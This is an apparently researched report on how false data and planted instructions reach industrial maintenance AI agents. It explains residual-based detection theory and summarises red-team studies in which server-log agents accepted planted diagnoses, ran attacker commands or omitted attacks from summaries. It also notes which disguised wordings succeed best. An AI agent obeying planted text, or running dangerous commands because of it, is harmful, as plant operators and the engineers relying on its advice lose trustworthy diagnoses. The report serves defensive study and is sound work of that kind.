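# Physical-world data as a route for prompt injection into AI agents

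## How physical data reaches an AI agent

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts text where a language model will read it, and the model treats the text as an instruction. The best-known cases involve web pages and emails. Companies now also connect language models to pumps, chillers and inspection robots, and these models read sensor values, equipment logs, labels, maintenance notes and operator screens. Anyone who can alter that material may be able to influence the model's decisions. Their chance of success depends on what the material can carry and how it is checked before the model reads it.

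### The parts of the system

A language model takes in text and produces text. Its context is all the input it receives before it responds or acts, including standing instructions, the user's question, documents, and the results of earlier steps. A vision-language model takes in images as well as text and produces text.

An AI agent is a language model that reads inputs, chooses actions and carries them out through tools or machines. A tool can be as simple as a database query or a form for ordering repairs. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (Zhou and Patel, 2026) describes a typical loop in which the model writes a plan, writes code to carry it out, reads the output, and repeats these steps until it has an answer. Each output is added to the model's context.

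A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that runs a plant's pumps, valves and motors. A supervisory system, known as SCADA, gathers data from many controllers and sends them commands. The operator watches and intervenes through a screen called the human-machine interface (HMI). Engineers often arrange this equipment in numbered levels. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, puts sensors at level 0, PLCs at level 1, SCADA and HMIs at level 2 and the plant's long-term data store at level 3. Language models typically run in the business network at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant rather than read directly from its equipment.

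### From a bearing to a work order

For example, a vibration sensor on a pump's bearing housing turns the shaking into a small electrical signal. The PLC samples the signal and scales it into a number with a unit, say 2.8 millimetres per second. Its program compares the number with limits that an engineer has set, and can raise an alarm or stop the motor. No language model is involved in these steps. The SCADA system collects the number, shows it on the HMI and passes it to a historian, a database that keeps years of measurements. Telemetry is the general word for the logs, measurements and traces that a system records about itself.

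After the historian, practice varies. O’Donncha, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data*, document one route in detail. Their system, IBM's Condition Insight, works inside the software that companies use to schedule maintenance, and it never receives the fast raw signal. An upstream system first condenses the signal into one value per interval:

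v_i = A(x(t)), for t between t_(i−1) and t_i

Here x(t) is the raw signal, A is an operation such as averaging or summing, and v_i is the value the maintenance software stores. Ordinary code then searches the stored values for anything unusual. For a meter that measures a level, such as temperature or pressure, the code computes the mean v̄ and standard deviation s of the history, and flags a reading when z_i = (v_i − v̄)/s is too far from zero. With a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3, a reading of 4.6 gives z = 6, which any usual threshold would flag. For a meter that only counts upward, such as running hours, the code checks the changes between readings and flags resets, odd rates and long flat stretches.

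The code writes its findings into an evidence packet, along with details of the pump, summaries of past repairs, alerts and a list of known ways such equipment fails. The packet enters the model's context and is its only information about the pump. The model explains the pump's condition, labels it "Normal", "Needs Attention" or "Not Enough Data", and recommends work. A separate set of fixed rules produces its own label, and the system compares the two. A person then decides whether to issue a work order, which sends a technician to the pump.

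Every check on this route compares the number with other numbers, and none inspects the bearing itself. The packet also has fields for a description of the machine and for lists of individual work orders, so some text typed by a person probably reaches the model even in this carefully built system.

### From a lens to an action

Photographs reach an agent more directly. The survey *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) describes robots and drones, equipped with vision-language models, that plan their own inspection rounds in substations and chemical plants, read meters, spot leaks, write reports and raise work orders.

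When such a robot stops in front of the pump, its camera records the pressure gauge and the nameplate as a grid of numbers, which software then resizes. In a typical vision-language model, an encoder cuts the picture into small squares, turns each square into a list of numbers, and places those lists in the context beside the text. The model then writes something like "gauge at 4 bar, oil below the seal", and the surrounding software turns that text into a report, a work order or a movement of the robot.

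In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) divide embodied AI systems into perception, reasoning and control layers, and observe that designers rarely pass uncertainty from one layer to the next. A half-legible digit on a gauge can therefore reach the reasoning layer as if it were certain. The image may also contain writing unrelated to the gauge, which the model reads too. An adversarial object, which is a physical object whose altered appearance makes a vision model misread it, can mislead the model without any writing.

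### Five channels

A physical data channel is any path by which information about the state of the physical world reaches the agent. The table describes common practice for five such channels, though individual plants will differ.

| Channel | Who can write to it | What it carries | Check it normally passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor values | The physical process itself; technicians who fit and calibrate sensors; anyone with access to the sensor or the control network | Numbers | Range and alarm limits in the PLC; sometimes a statistical test later |
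| Equipment logs | Controllers and software, automatically; engineers who name devices and word the alarms | Numbers, times and short text | Format check and access rights; rarely a check of the content |
| Labels and signs | Manufacturers, plant staff, and anyone who can walk up to the machine | Images that contain words and numbers | Often none; sometimes a match against the equipment register |
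| Maintenance notes | Technicians, engineers and contractors with a login | Free text, sometimes photographs | Login and required fields; sometimes a supervisor's review |
| Operator-screen text | Engineers who design the screens; operators who type comments; the PLC, which supplies the values | Numbers and free text, or an image if the agent reads a screenshot | Login for edits; usually no second check on the values |

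The kind of data a channel carries limits what an attacker can do with it. A vibration value is a number in a fixed field, so an attacker who controls it can make a failing pump look healthy but cannot use it to send the agent text. Notes, labels and screens can carry both false information and instructions. Logs fall in between, depending on how much text devices and engineers put into them.

Most of the checks concern who may write data and whether its format is right, and few concern whether the content is true. Plants where people read the data had no obvious use for sanitising, which means removing or replacing untrusted parts of an input before the model reads it. Maintenance notes are particularly awkward because an odd entry does not stand out much in them. Zhou and Patel found that people had written many of the work orders for their chillers by hand, without standard labels, in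 jargon and sometimes incompletely.

### A false fact and a planted order

An agent might decide each morning whether a cooling-water pump needs service. In this example, with invented figures, vibration is 6.8 millimetres per second, above the alarm limit of 4.5. The alarm log shows three high-vibration alarms in the past week. A photo of the nameplate gives the pump's model and rated speed, which the agent uses to look up the right limit. The technician has noted a noisy bearing, and the control screen shows the pump running with normal flow. The agent correctly concludes that the bearing is wearing out and asks for service.

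Now suppose somebody changes the note to include a false claim that a new bearing was fitted last night and that the high readings predate the repair. The agent reasons sensibly from this and reports that the pump can wait. This is an example of misleading context, which is false or slanted content that contains no instructions but leads the agent to a wrong conclusion.

Somebody could instead leave the note accurate about the bearing but add a line telling the agent which decision to report. That line is an injected instruction. If the agent follows it, it goes against all the evidence in its context.

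A human engineer would probably believe the false repair report but find the line addressed to a machine bizarre. This is a fair rule of thumb for telling the two apart, but genuine maintenance notes are also full of orders, such as a warning not to restart the pump before somebody changes the seal. An agent that ignored every order would miss information it needs, and language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data anyway. The two also need different checks. An engineer can disprove the false repair report by opening the pump or looking for the spare part in the stores record. A planted order is neither true nor false, so the check is whether its author had any authority over the agent.

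The other channels fit the same division. Spoofing means making a sensor or display report something false, such as a vibration reading of 2.8 when the bearing is shaking at 6.8. The false reading is misleading context for the agent. A nameplate with the wrong rated speed is also misleading context, because it leads the agent to look up the wrong limit. Plants had this problem long before they had language models. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, lists among possible incidents inaccurate information sent to operators to hide unauthorised changes or provoke the wrong response.

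Planted instructions are a newer threat than misleading context. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for text that an attacker plants in material the model will later retrieve, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The attack is indirect because the attacker doesn't have to type anything to the model. CISA and ASD's ACSC list prompt injection among the risks that AI brings into industrial plants. Misleading context isn't strictly prompt injection, but it reaches the model through the same channels and can lead to the same wrong decision about a pump.

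### Agents in maintenance today

Zhou, Patel and Bhattacharyya (2026) report in *Deployed AI Agents for Industrial Asset Management* that CodeReAct, the agent with the plan-and-code loop, already runs in a mission-critical data center and is part of Maximo, IBM's maintenance software. The agent covers pumps, chillers, compressors and cooling towers, and engineers on site reported 25 to 40% faster diagnosis.

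When O'Donncha and colleagues described Condition Insight, customers had early access, and the team had evaluated it on about 1,500 machines at 14 sites. It took 15 to 30 seconds to do a review that practitioners estimated at 20 to 30 minutes. It only gave advice, but in an undated product announcement IBM says these capabilities will "soon" create or update work orders automatically "with minimal user intervention". That would remove one person who might catch a false note.

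Other companies are also developing such agents. *First Demonstration of Multi-Agent LLM System for Million-Scale Optical Link Management* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a joint project with the Chinese company Baidu, describes agents that manage faults across millions of optical links in production data centers and reports a fall of more than 60% in fault incidents. *Ovation AI Predictive Maintenance Agent*, a product sheet from the control-system maker Emerson, describes an agent that interprets sensor trends and alarms and gives "advisory-only recommendations".

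Other systems have been tested only in research settings. *IndustryAssetEQA* (Shyalika, Patel and Sheth, 2026) describes a prototype that summarises a window of telemetry, answers an engineer's question about it and checks the answer against the stored evidence. The design would forward approved recommendations as work orders, but the tests used four existing datasets. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) describes agents with much more power. In its simulated six-module factory, each module has an agent that can call the machine's functions directly.

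*Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 publications and placed 75.0% of the systems at the prototype or early validation stage. Only 9.1% came with deployment-oriented evidence. The review probably misses commercial products that have no published paper. The maintenance agents closest to everyday use mostly advise people, and direct control of machines appears mainly in simulation, so a successful attack today would more likely cause a missed or unnecessary repair than make a valve move.

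### How researchers score an attack

To test an attack, researchers run the agent on a task many times with the planted material in place. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. If the attacker wants a worn pump passed as healthy, and the agent passes it in 30 of 100 trials, the rate is 30%. Rates from different studies are often not comparable because researchers define success differently. One study may count a wrong sentence in the agent's answer, while another may require that the agent cancel a work order.

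The rate also means little without trials in which nobody attacks, because agents make mistakes unprovoked. When Zhou and Patel gave CodeReAct 36 maintenance requests, it completed 72% of them with one language model and 56% with another, before they let it reflect on its failures and retry. O'Donncha and colleagues found that 21.4% of a model's statements lacked support in the evidence when it read the raw maintenance data, compared with 0.3% when it read the prepared packet under the same prompt. Language models' output is also usually somewhat random, so the same input can produce different answers.

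The experimenter therefore also needs trials with the same pump and the same data but nothing planted. If the agent passes the worn pump in 22 of 100 such trials, the attack accounts for only about 8 of the 30 percentage points. Even that difference could be due to chance, because with 100 trials on each side its 95% margin of error is about 12 points.

Comparing the agent's behaviour with and without an attack matters more for misleading context than for injected instructions. An injected instruction often asks for something the agent would almost never do on its own, so the rate at which it complies is roughly the effect of the attack. A false fact pushes the agent towards an ordinary decision that it might have made anyway. For example, an agent that decides every morning whether to service a pump might choose the same action without the attack.

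A low attack success rate can also mislead. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on multiple-choice questions about which repair fits a given set of sensor conditions. When the study inverted the conditions, making the original answer wrong, the leading model still chose that answer 63% of the time. An agent that responds this way might withstand a false vibration reading simply because it makes little use of the reading. An experimenter can check for this by varying the true vibration, with no attacker involved, and seeing whether the agent's decision changes.

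## What theory says about detecting false data

Control engineers have proved how many false sensor readings a monitoring system can detect or correct if it has a mathematical model of the plant. More recently, computer scientists have tried to define what it means for a language model to separate instructions from data, and to measure how well models do it. The engineers' theorems apply to misleading context if it is numerical. The work on language models is mostly about injected instructions, and neither body of work covers a false sentence in a maintenance note.

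### The residual test

Much of the engineering theory comes from power grids, where a control centre has to work out the condition of a whole network from scattered meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, start from the standard measurement model:

z = Hx + e

Here x is the state, a list of n quantities the operator wants to know. The list z holds m meter readings, and e holds the meters' small random errors. The matrix H describes how each reading depends on the state. In a grid, the layout and electrical properties of the lines determine H.

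The control centre finds the state x̂ that best fits the readings z, then calculates the readings Hx̂ expected from that state. The difference, z − Hx̂, is the residual. If its length ‖z − Hx̂‖ exceeds a threshold τ, the software reports bad data. When the meter errors follow a normal distribution, the engineer can calculate the τ that gives a chosen false-alarm rate.

For example, three thermometers on a well-mixed tank give three readings of one unknown temperature. Suppose each is usually accurate to about 1 degree and the engineer accepts a 5% false alarm rate, which puts the threshold τ at about 2.4. Readings of 70, 71 and 72 have a best fit of 71 and a residual of length 1.4, so they pass. Readings of 70, 71 and 95 have a residual of length about 20, so they set off the alarm.

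Now suppose someone adds 20 degrees to all three normal readings. They become 90, 91 and 92, the best fit becomes 91, and the residual is still 1.4. The readings agree as closely as before, but the tank appears 20 degrees hotter than it is.

Liu and colleagues first published the general form of this result in 2009. Let a be the false data added to the readings. If a = Hc for some c, the false data are exactly the change the meters would have shown had the state really moved by c. The best fit then moves to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

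(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is the old residual, so a stricter threshold would not help.

The attacker needs to know H, which changes whenever the company takes a line out of service, and to alter meters that are often behind fences. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, however, Liu and colleagues found that altering 10 was usually enough to give one state variable a chosen false value. They used a simplified linear model of power flow and noted that experienced operators might still notice something odd. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) found that the more realistic nonlinear model has the same weakness, as long as the false readings obey the equations of power flow.

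The test also needs more readings than unknowns. If a pump has one vibration sensor and no model linking vibration to anything else, there is one reading and one unknown. The best fit then always matches the reading exactly, so the residual is zero even if the reading is false.

*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that, in the linear model, protecting a set of basic measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect consistent false data. A basic set contains just enough readings to determine the whole state. Any false change of state would have to alter at least one of these readings, which the attacker cannot touch. For the tank, one protected thermometer is enough. If it stays at 70 while the other two go to 91 and 92, the residual jumps to about 18.

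The number of readings to protect grows with the size of the plant, because a basic set has as many readings as there are unknowns. The theorem also assumes that these readings are protected, and protecting them may be the hard part in practice.

### Outvoting false sensors

A residual alarm warns the operator that something is wrong but does not give the true temperature. If three thermometers read 70, 71 and 95, and the 95 is false, the average is 78.7, well above both correct readings, while the median is 71. With one false sensor out of three, the median always lies within the range of the two correct readings.

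This protection fails once two of the three are false. If the tank is at 70 and the attacker makes two thermometers read 95 and 96, the median is 95. To outvote q false sensors of the same kind, a plant needs at least 2q + 1 sensors, so that most are correct. Detecting a disagreement takes only q + 1, because one correct reading can differ from the rest. But an operator whose two thermometers read 70 and 95 can't tell which one is wrong.

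Sensors of different kinds can also check each other if physics links what they measure. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out when this is enough. In their model the state changes by a known rule, x(t+1) = Ax(t), and p sensors report y(t) = Cx(t) + a(t), where a(t) is zero except at the attacked sensors. They proved that a decoder can recover the state from T rounds of readings, despite q false sensors, exactly when

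|supp(Cd) ∪ supp(CAd) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)d)| > 2q for every d ≠ 0

The letter d stands for the difference between two possible states, and supp is the set of sensors whose readings differ between those states. In words, any two different states must produce different readings on more than 2q sensors.

To see why this is necessary, suppose two states differ in only 2q sensors, and half of those sensors report the first state while the other half report the second. Either half could be false, and both explanations need only q false sensors. The readings are identical in the two cases, so no algorithm can tell them apart.

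The number of false sensors that can be corrected is therefore always less than p/2. Fawzi and colleagues also showed that almost all combinations of A and C reach the maximum, which is one false sensor out of three or four, and two out of five. "Almost all" has a technical meaning here, and a real plant can easily be an exception. For example, if a tank exchanges nothing with the rest of the plant, only its own thermometers carry information about it, so even a hundred sensors elsewhere cannot help correct their false readings.

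Later work has kept the same basic condition. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) restates it as a requirement that after any 2q sensors are removed, the remaining ones still determine the state. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a survey, gives it in the same form. *Detection of Sensor Attack and Resilient State Estimation* (2018) extends it to a class of nonlinear systems.

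Fawzi and colleagues' result is strong because they let the false readings take any value. But they assume that the defender knows A and C, that honest readings contain no noise, and that the attacker falsifies the same sensors throughout. Finding the smallest set of false sensors that explains the data is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large system. They offer a faster substitute, which needs a stronger condition to work.

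The most important assumption for AI agents is probably the limit q. The limit applies to false readings rather than break-ins, and an attack on the link that carries a reading counts the same as an attack on the sensor. Someone who can write to the SCADA system or the historian may be able to change every reading at once, much as the Stuxnet worm fed operators recorded values. Then q equals p, and redundancy gives no protection.

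A smarter decision-maker does not get around the limit either. Fawzi and colleagues found that if any controller can stabilise the plant despite the false sensors, the state can also be recovered. Even approximate recovery may not be enough. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which studies learned controllers in mobile networks, notes that an estimate can get gradually worse while a safety guarantee that depends on it fails all at once. For example, if the alarm threshold is 4.5 millimetres per second, an error of 0.2 millimetres per second can determine whether a pump gets serviced.

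### Measuring the separation of instructions and data

None of these tests would catch an injected instruction, because an instruction isn't a measurement. Whether the instruction works depends on how the language model processes its context.

The model splits the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In a standard model, the word "stop" gets the same embedding whether it came from the operator or from a contractor's note. Developers put labels and markers around untrusted text and train models to respect them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these as useful engineering practices that do not create a hard security boundary.

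Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a way to measure the problem. They treat a model g as a function with two inputs, one for the task and one for the data. They then take a probe, a short request unrelated to the task, and compare what happens when it sits in each input:

separation = average of D( g(task, probe + data), g(task + probe, data) )

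D measures how different the two sets of outputs are. A model that simply joined its inputs together would behave the same in both cases and score zero, while one that never followed instructions in its data would score high.

Nobody can compute this exactly for a real model, so the team built a test called SEP with 9,160 items. In one item, the task is to judge the sentiment of a business report, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" almost never appears in an answer unless the model has obeyed the probe. The practical score is the share of probes that a model leaves unanswered when they are in the data, counting only those it answers when they are in the instructions.

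With no special precautions, the nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2%, and GPT-4 scored 20.8%. The team then tried three remedies. The averages below cover the seven open models. Utility is the share of probes a model answered when it was supposed to.

| Remedy | Separation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Prompts that mark the data and forbid obeying it | 52.6% | 62.3% |
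| Automatically optimised prompts | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Further training on separation | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Training nearly solved the problem on this test but made the models noticeably worse at following real instructions. With a tailored prompt, GPT-4 did much better than the open models, reaching 95.3% with no loss of utility. However, Zverev and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may have had an unfair advantage because it had helped write the test items.

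These models are now old, so the definition is more useful than the scores. The test also has weaknesses. Smaller models often separated better than larger ones from the same family, possibly because they struggled to do two tasks at once, which is not a desirable form of safety. *SecOPD* (2026), which still uses SEP, notes that checking for a telltale word can overcount obedience, since a model may quote the planted request without following it. The probes are also harmless and off-topic, while an attacker would choose wording that suits the task. A planted order among the genuine ones in a maintenance note may be much harder to pick out than a question about crows.

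### Whether a boundary is possible

One response is to change the model itself. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives a token its usual embedding when it appears in instructions and a version rotated by a fixed 90 degrees when it appears in data. The surrounding software has to identify which text is data, which is realistic for a maintenance agent that loads notes from a database.

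Separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than those of ordinary models given the same training. On one standard test of indirect prompt injection, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, and on another from 45.6% to 28.1%. The models weren't trained to resist attacks, so the improvement seems to come from the change in design. The new design makes the boundary easier for the model to learn but doesn't guarantee that the model will keep to it.

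Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that perfect prevention is impossible while trusted and untrusted text share one processing path. Part of their proof concerns guessing whether a piece of the model's internal state came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

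P = ½(1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is 1 when the two kinds of text never produce the same internal states and 0 when they produce each state equally often. The two share words, and each word has only one embedding, so TV is below 1 at the first step and some error is unavoidable.

This result has two limits. A single word rarely reveals who wrote it, but a model also uses the words around it, and Pant and colleagues assume rather than prove that the overlap remains in the deeper states that reflect this context. The theorem also rules out only perfect detection. With a total variation distance of 0.98, the error would be 1%, which might be tolerable in an agent that gives advice but unacceptable in one that opens valves.

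The security property in the theorem is also narrow. It requires that decisions such as whether to use a tool depend on the meaning of untrusted text, not on how it is encoded. An agent that believes a false repair report is responding to the report's meaning, so it satisfies the property. Obeying a plainly worded planted order may not violate the property either, although the authors list prompt injection among the attacks it captures.

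David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem in a December 2025 blog post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL is a language for querying databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a query into something like a web form, and the database runs it as a command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the user's values separate from the command so that the database never runs them as commands.

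David C argues that developers should not expect a similar fix for prompt injection, because a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far and has no separate place for values. David C therefore prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and says the risk may never go away completely.

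Its main advice is to limit what the system can do, using fixed rules outside the model. For example, it recommends that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. An agent reading a contractor's note could then do no more than the contractor could. Pant and colleagues likewise exclude systems in which an external mechanism authorises the actions from their theorem. The claim that there will be no full fix is a judgement about present technology, but the advice seems sound even if that claim turns out to be wrong.

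An agent that perfectly separated instructions from data could still be misled by false data. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, divide an agent's data into a trusted part, such as the sender's name that an email system supplies, and an untrusted part, such as the message. In the attacks they study, the model mistakes untrusted data for trusted data, so it keeps working on the user's task but with false information about where something came from. Against leading defences, injected instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of trials, while this kind of false data succeeded in up to 50.0%.

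### Free text, images and missing plant models

The false repair report from the pump example can mislead the agent without either kind of confusion. The agent can know that the note is data and who wrote it, and still believe that the pump has a new bearing. No matrix H connects the note to the other evidence, so there is no residual to compute. Software could check part of the claim indirectly, for example by looking up whether the stores issued a bearing that night, but somebody has to decide in advance which claims to check.

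Counting sources is also harder with text, because five notes that agree may all come from one login, or four of the writers may have copied the first note. The 2q + 1 rule applies only if there is a limit on how many sources the attacker controls.

A residual test can check only the numbers that software extracts from an image. It can check a gauge reading taken from a photograph, for example, but not writing elsewhere in the picture. Several cameras that feed the same vision model may also provide less redundancy than they seem to, because one altered object could cause the same error in all their readings.

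Finally, the engineers' guarantees depend on an explicit model of the plant, and a language model normally has none that anyone can inspect. It may have learned that a failing bearing tends to run hot, and it may detect when vibration and temperature disagree. But nobody can write down its A, C or H or calculate which false readings it would miss. Ma and colleagues add that reasoning in language leaves out forces, friction and timing, which often determine whether an action is physically safe. Engineers can run a separate detector on the numbers before the agent reads them. The theorems then apply to that detector, but not to what the agent concludes from the detector's output and the accompanying notes.

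## Experiments with equipment logs, alarms and operator screens

Researchers have to test what an agent concludes from the text it reads, because no theorem covers it. Most of their tests use logs from ordinary computer systems. Software writes these logs automatically, much as controllers write a plant's logs, and agents read both kinds to find out what has gone wrong.

Equipment logs differ from website logs mainly in who can add text to them. When a request to a website fails, the site's software often records the request, including whatever the visitor typed, so a stranger can add text to the log without breaking in. Equipment alarms usually consist of a fixed message that an engineer wrote in advance, plus a number and a time. An attacker would normally need a login, or help from someone who has one, to add a sentence to a plant's alarm log. The experiments are therefore better evidence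 of what agents do with planted text than of how easily an outsider could get it into a factory's records.

### Plausible diagnoses in server logs

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that handle faults in computer systems. An alert starts the agent, which reads logs and measurements, names a cause and proposes a remedy. A maintenance agent for a pump works in much the same way. The attacker in the study had no login and could use only the parts of the system open to the public.

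The planted text gave a false but plausible explanation for the errors in the log and recommended a fix that would leave the system open to attack, such as going back to an old software version with a known security hole. It therefore combines misleading context with something close to an injected instruction, though the recommendation is worded as help with the task the agent already has.

The team ran five trials of every combination of two agent designs, two language models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1), three test applications and three harmful fixes, for a total of 180 trials. An attack counted as successful if the agent proposed the attacker's fix. Another language model judged whether it had, and the team checked 20 of these verdicts by hand and found no mistakes. The average attack success rate was 90%.

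The attacks' success rate depended most on the application. It was 97% for a social network and 82% for a hotel booking site, which recorded only web addresses and so garbled the planted text. The attacks succeeded 96% of the time against GPT-4o and 84% against GPT-4.1. In a smaller test where the agent inspected the system on a schedule instead of responding to an alert, the attack worked in 11 of 15 runs.

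Pasquini and colleagues then replaced the plausible diagnosis with ten standard prompt injection phrasings that openly tell a model to drop its instructions. They tested these on the combination that had been easiest to attack, and none worked. The agent flagged the text as malicious in 53.6% of runs and ignored it in 42.9%. With only about 30 runs, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%, which is far below 90%. The phrasings came from public web pages, so the experiment does not test the best direct order an attacker could write.

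The agents also made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's version, which the attacker had not mentioned, and added it to the explanation. An engineer who checked that detail would find it correct and might trust the rest. This matters for maintenance agents that only give advice, because their main safeguard is the person who reads it.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a plant. The test applications had no real fault, and the attacker's own traffic caused the errors that set off the alert, so the agent had no evidence of a real fault to set against the false explanation. A worn bearing does leave evidence in the vibration and temperature readings, and an agent might weigh it against a planted explanation. Both models are also old now, so the percentages are out of date. The tendency to accept a ready-made explanation seems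 more likely to carry over, at least where logs contain free text such as operators' comments.

### Obeying a command and being influenced by it

Pasquini's study measured only whether the agent proposed the attacker's fix. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) used a finer measure. The test has 32 pieces of planted text in five kinds of cloud computing records, plus 10 harmless records for comparison. The agent could read the records and issue commands, which the test software intercepted before they took effect. Shah ran each item five times on each of eight models, for 160 attack trials per model under each set of standing instructions.

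A trial counts as a hijack if the agent's first dangerous command is the planted one, word for word. It counts as influenced if the agent issues any dangerous command, such as one that changes access rights. The table shows results for trials in which the agent's standing instructions allowed it to investigate and fix problems.

| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on harmless records | Flagged the planted text |
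|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 10.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% | 71.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command, but it ran some other dangerous command in 19.4% of the attack trials and in none of the 50 trials with harmless records. The planted text apparently changed the model's behavior even though the model didn't obey it. Counting only obedience would have made the model look perfectly safe.

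Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless records as on planted ones, so subtracting one rate from the other would suggest that the attacks had no effect. Yet it ran the attacker's exact command in 14 of the 160 attack trials. The subtraction is also only a rough measure, because the harmless records described different incidents from the planted ones.

Models also didn't always resist the attacks they noticed. Both Claude models flagged most of the planted text but still ran some dangerous commands. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro called a planted command suspicious, removed the most obviously malicious part and ran the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system.

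Shah also found signs that plausible text works better than blunt text. GPT-4o refused one blunt override in all five trials but followed a command that cited an invented procedure number in all five. Devstral justified running a planted command by saying the logs documented the fix. This evidence is weaker than Pasquini's because Shah wrote all the planted text and decided which items counted as obvious or disguised.

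When the standing instructions told the agent to report its findings and not carry out fixes, the hijack rate fell to 30.0% for Llama and to below 2% for every other model. But the test counted only commands, so a maintenance agent that only gives advice could have repeated the planted explanation to an engineer, recommended the planted fix, and still passed.

Shah's agent could issue any command, which few agents in plants can do, and Shah describes the results as an upper bound for agents with narrower tools. The trials with harmless records may be more relevant to maintenance. Some of these records described resolved incidents and the steps people had taken, to test whether a model would repeat them. Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of the trials with harmless records. A pump's repair history consists largely of finished work, so an agent that mistakes it for new orders would cause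 trouble even without an attacker.

### Labelling, summarising and recommending

The same planted text can have very different effects depending on what the agent has to produce. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, studied logs that security staff read to spot intruders. They asked GPT-4o mini to label each log entry, summarise it, or recommend a response. The model had no tools, so it could only write text.

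Each test condition used 200 synthetic log entries, of which 120 recorded an attack on a computer system. Those 120 entries also contained planted text meant to make the model overlook the attack. The table shows the success rates when the model had no special protection. The main results have a margin of error of about 7 to 9 percentage points.

| Planted text | Labelling | Summarising | Recommending |
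|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order to ignore earlier instructions | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| False claim of authority | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Imitation of the log's own structure | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Order made to look like encoded data | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Summarising was the most vulnerable task on average. Text that imitated the log's structure almost always spoiled the summary. The spoiled summaries omitted the attack, played it down or described it as needing no action, but none explicitly labelled it harmless. Pandey and Bhujang note that a monitor checking only for a wrong label would miss nearly all of these cases.

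Part of the difference between tasks comes from the scoring. A label counted as wrong only if it was the word "benign", while a summary could fail in several ways. The failed summaries don't seem to result from the model simply summarizing poorly, because no summary failed in the last row of the table, where the planted text had no effect.

The false claims of authority complicate the idea that plausible diagnoses work better than commands, because they were commands too. They were written as if by a security manager and told the model how to label the entry. Text that openly told the model to abandon its instructions did badly. In all three studies, the texts that worked looked as if they belonged in the record, whether they gave a diagnosis, cited a procedure or imitated a colleague's remark. This resemblance is a problem for maintenance records, which are full of genuine diagnoses, procedure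 numbers and remarks from colleagues.

Maintenance agents such as Condition Insight also do something close to summarising, and an agent might summarise a night's alarms for the morning shift. A summary that leaves out one alarm looks much like a summary of a quiet night. But Pandey and Bhujang put the planted text inside the entry it was meant to hide. A vibration alarm has no room for such text, so an attacker in a plant would have to plant it in a different record, and the study doesn't show whether text in one record can hide another record.

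The study covers one small model and made-up logs, and it gives a good reason not to rely on its numbers for long. Its simple simulator, built from earlier published results on prompt injection, predicted that direct orders would succeed in 92% of the unprotected labelling trials, but the actual rate was 0%.

### Forged records

Newer models resist planted instructions much better, at least in standard tests, but they still have trouble with planted data. In the data attacks that Choi and colleagues study, the model g treats the attacker's text x as if it were in the trusted part of the data:

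g(task, trusted, untrusted + x) ≈ g(task, trusted + x, untrusted)

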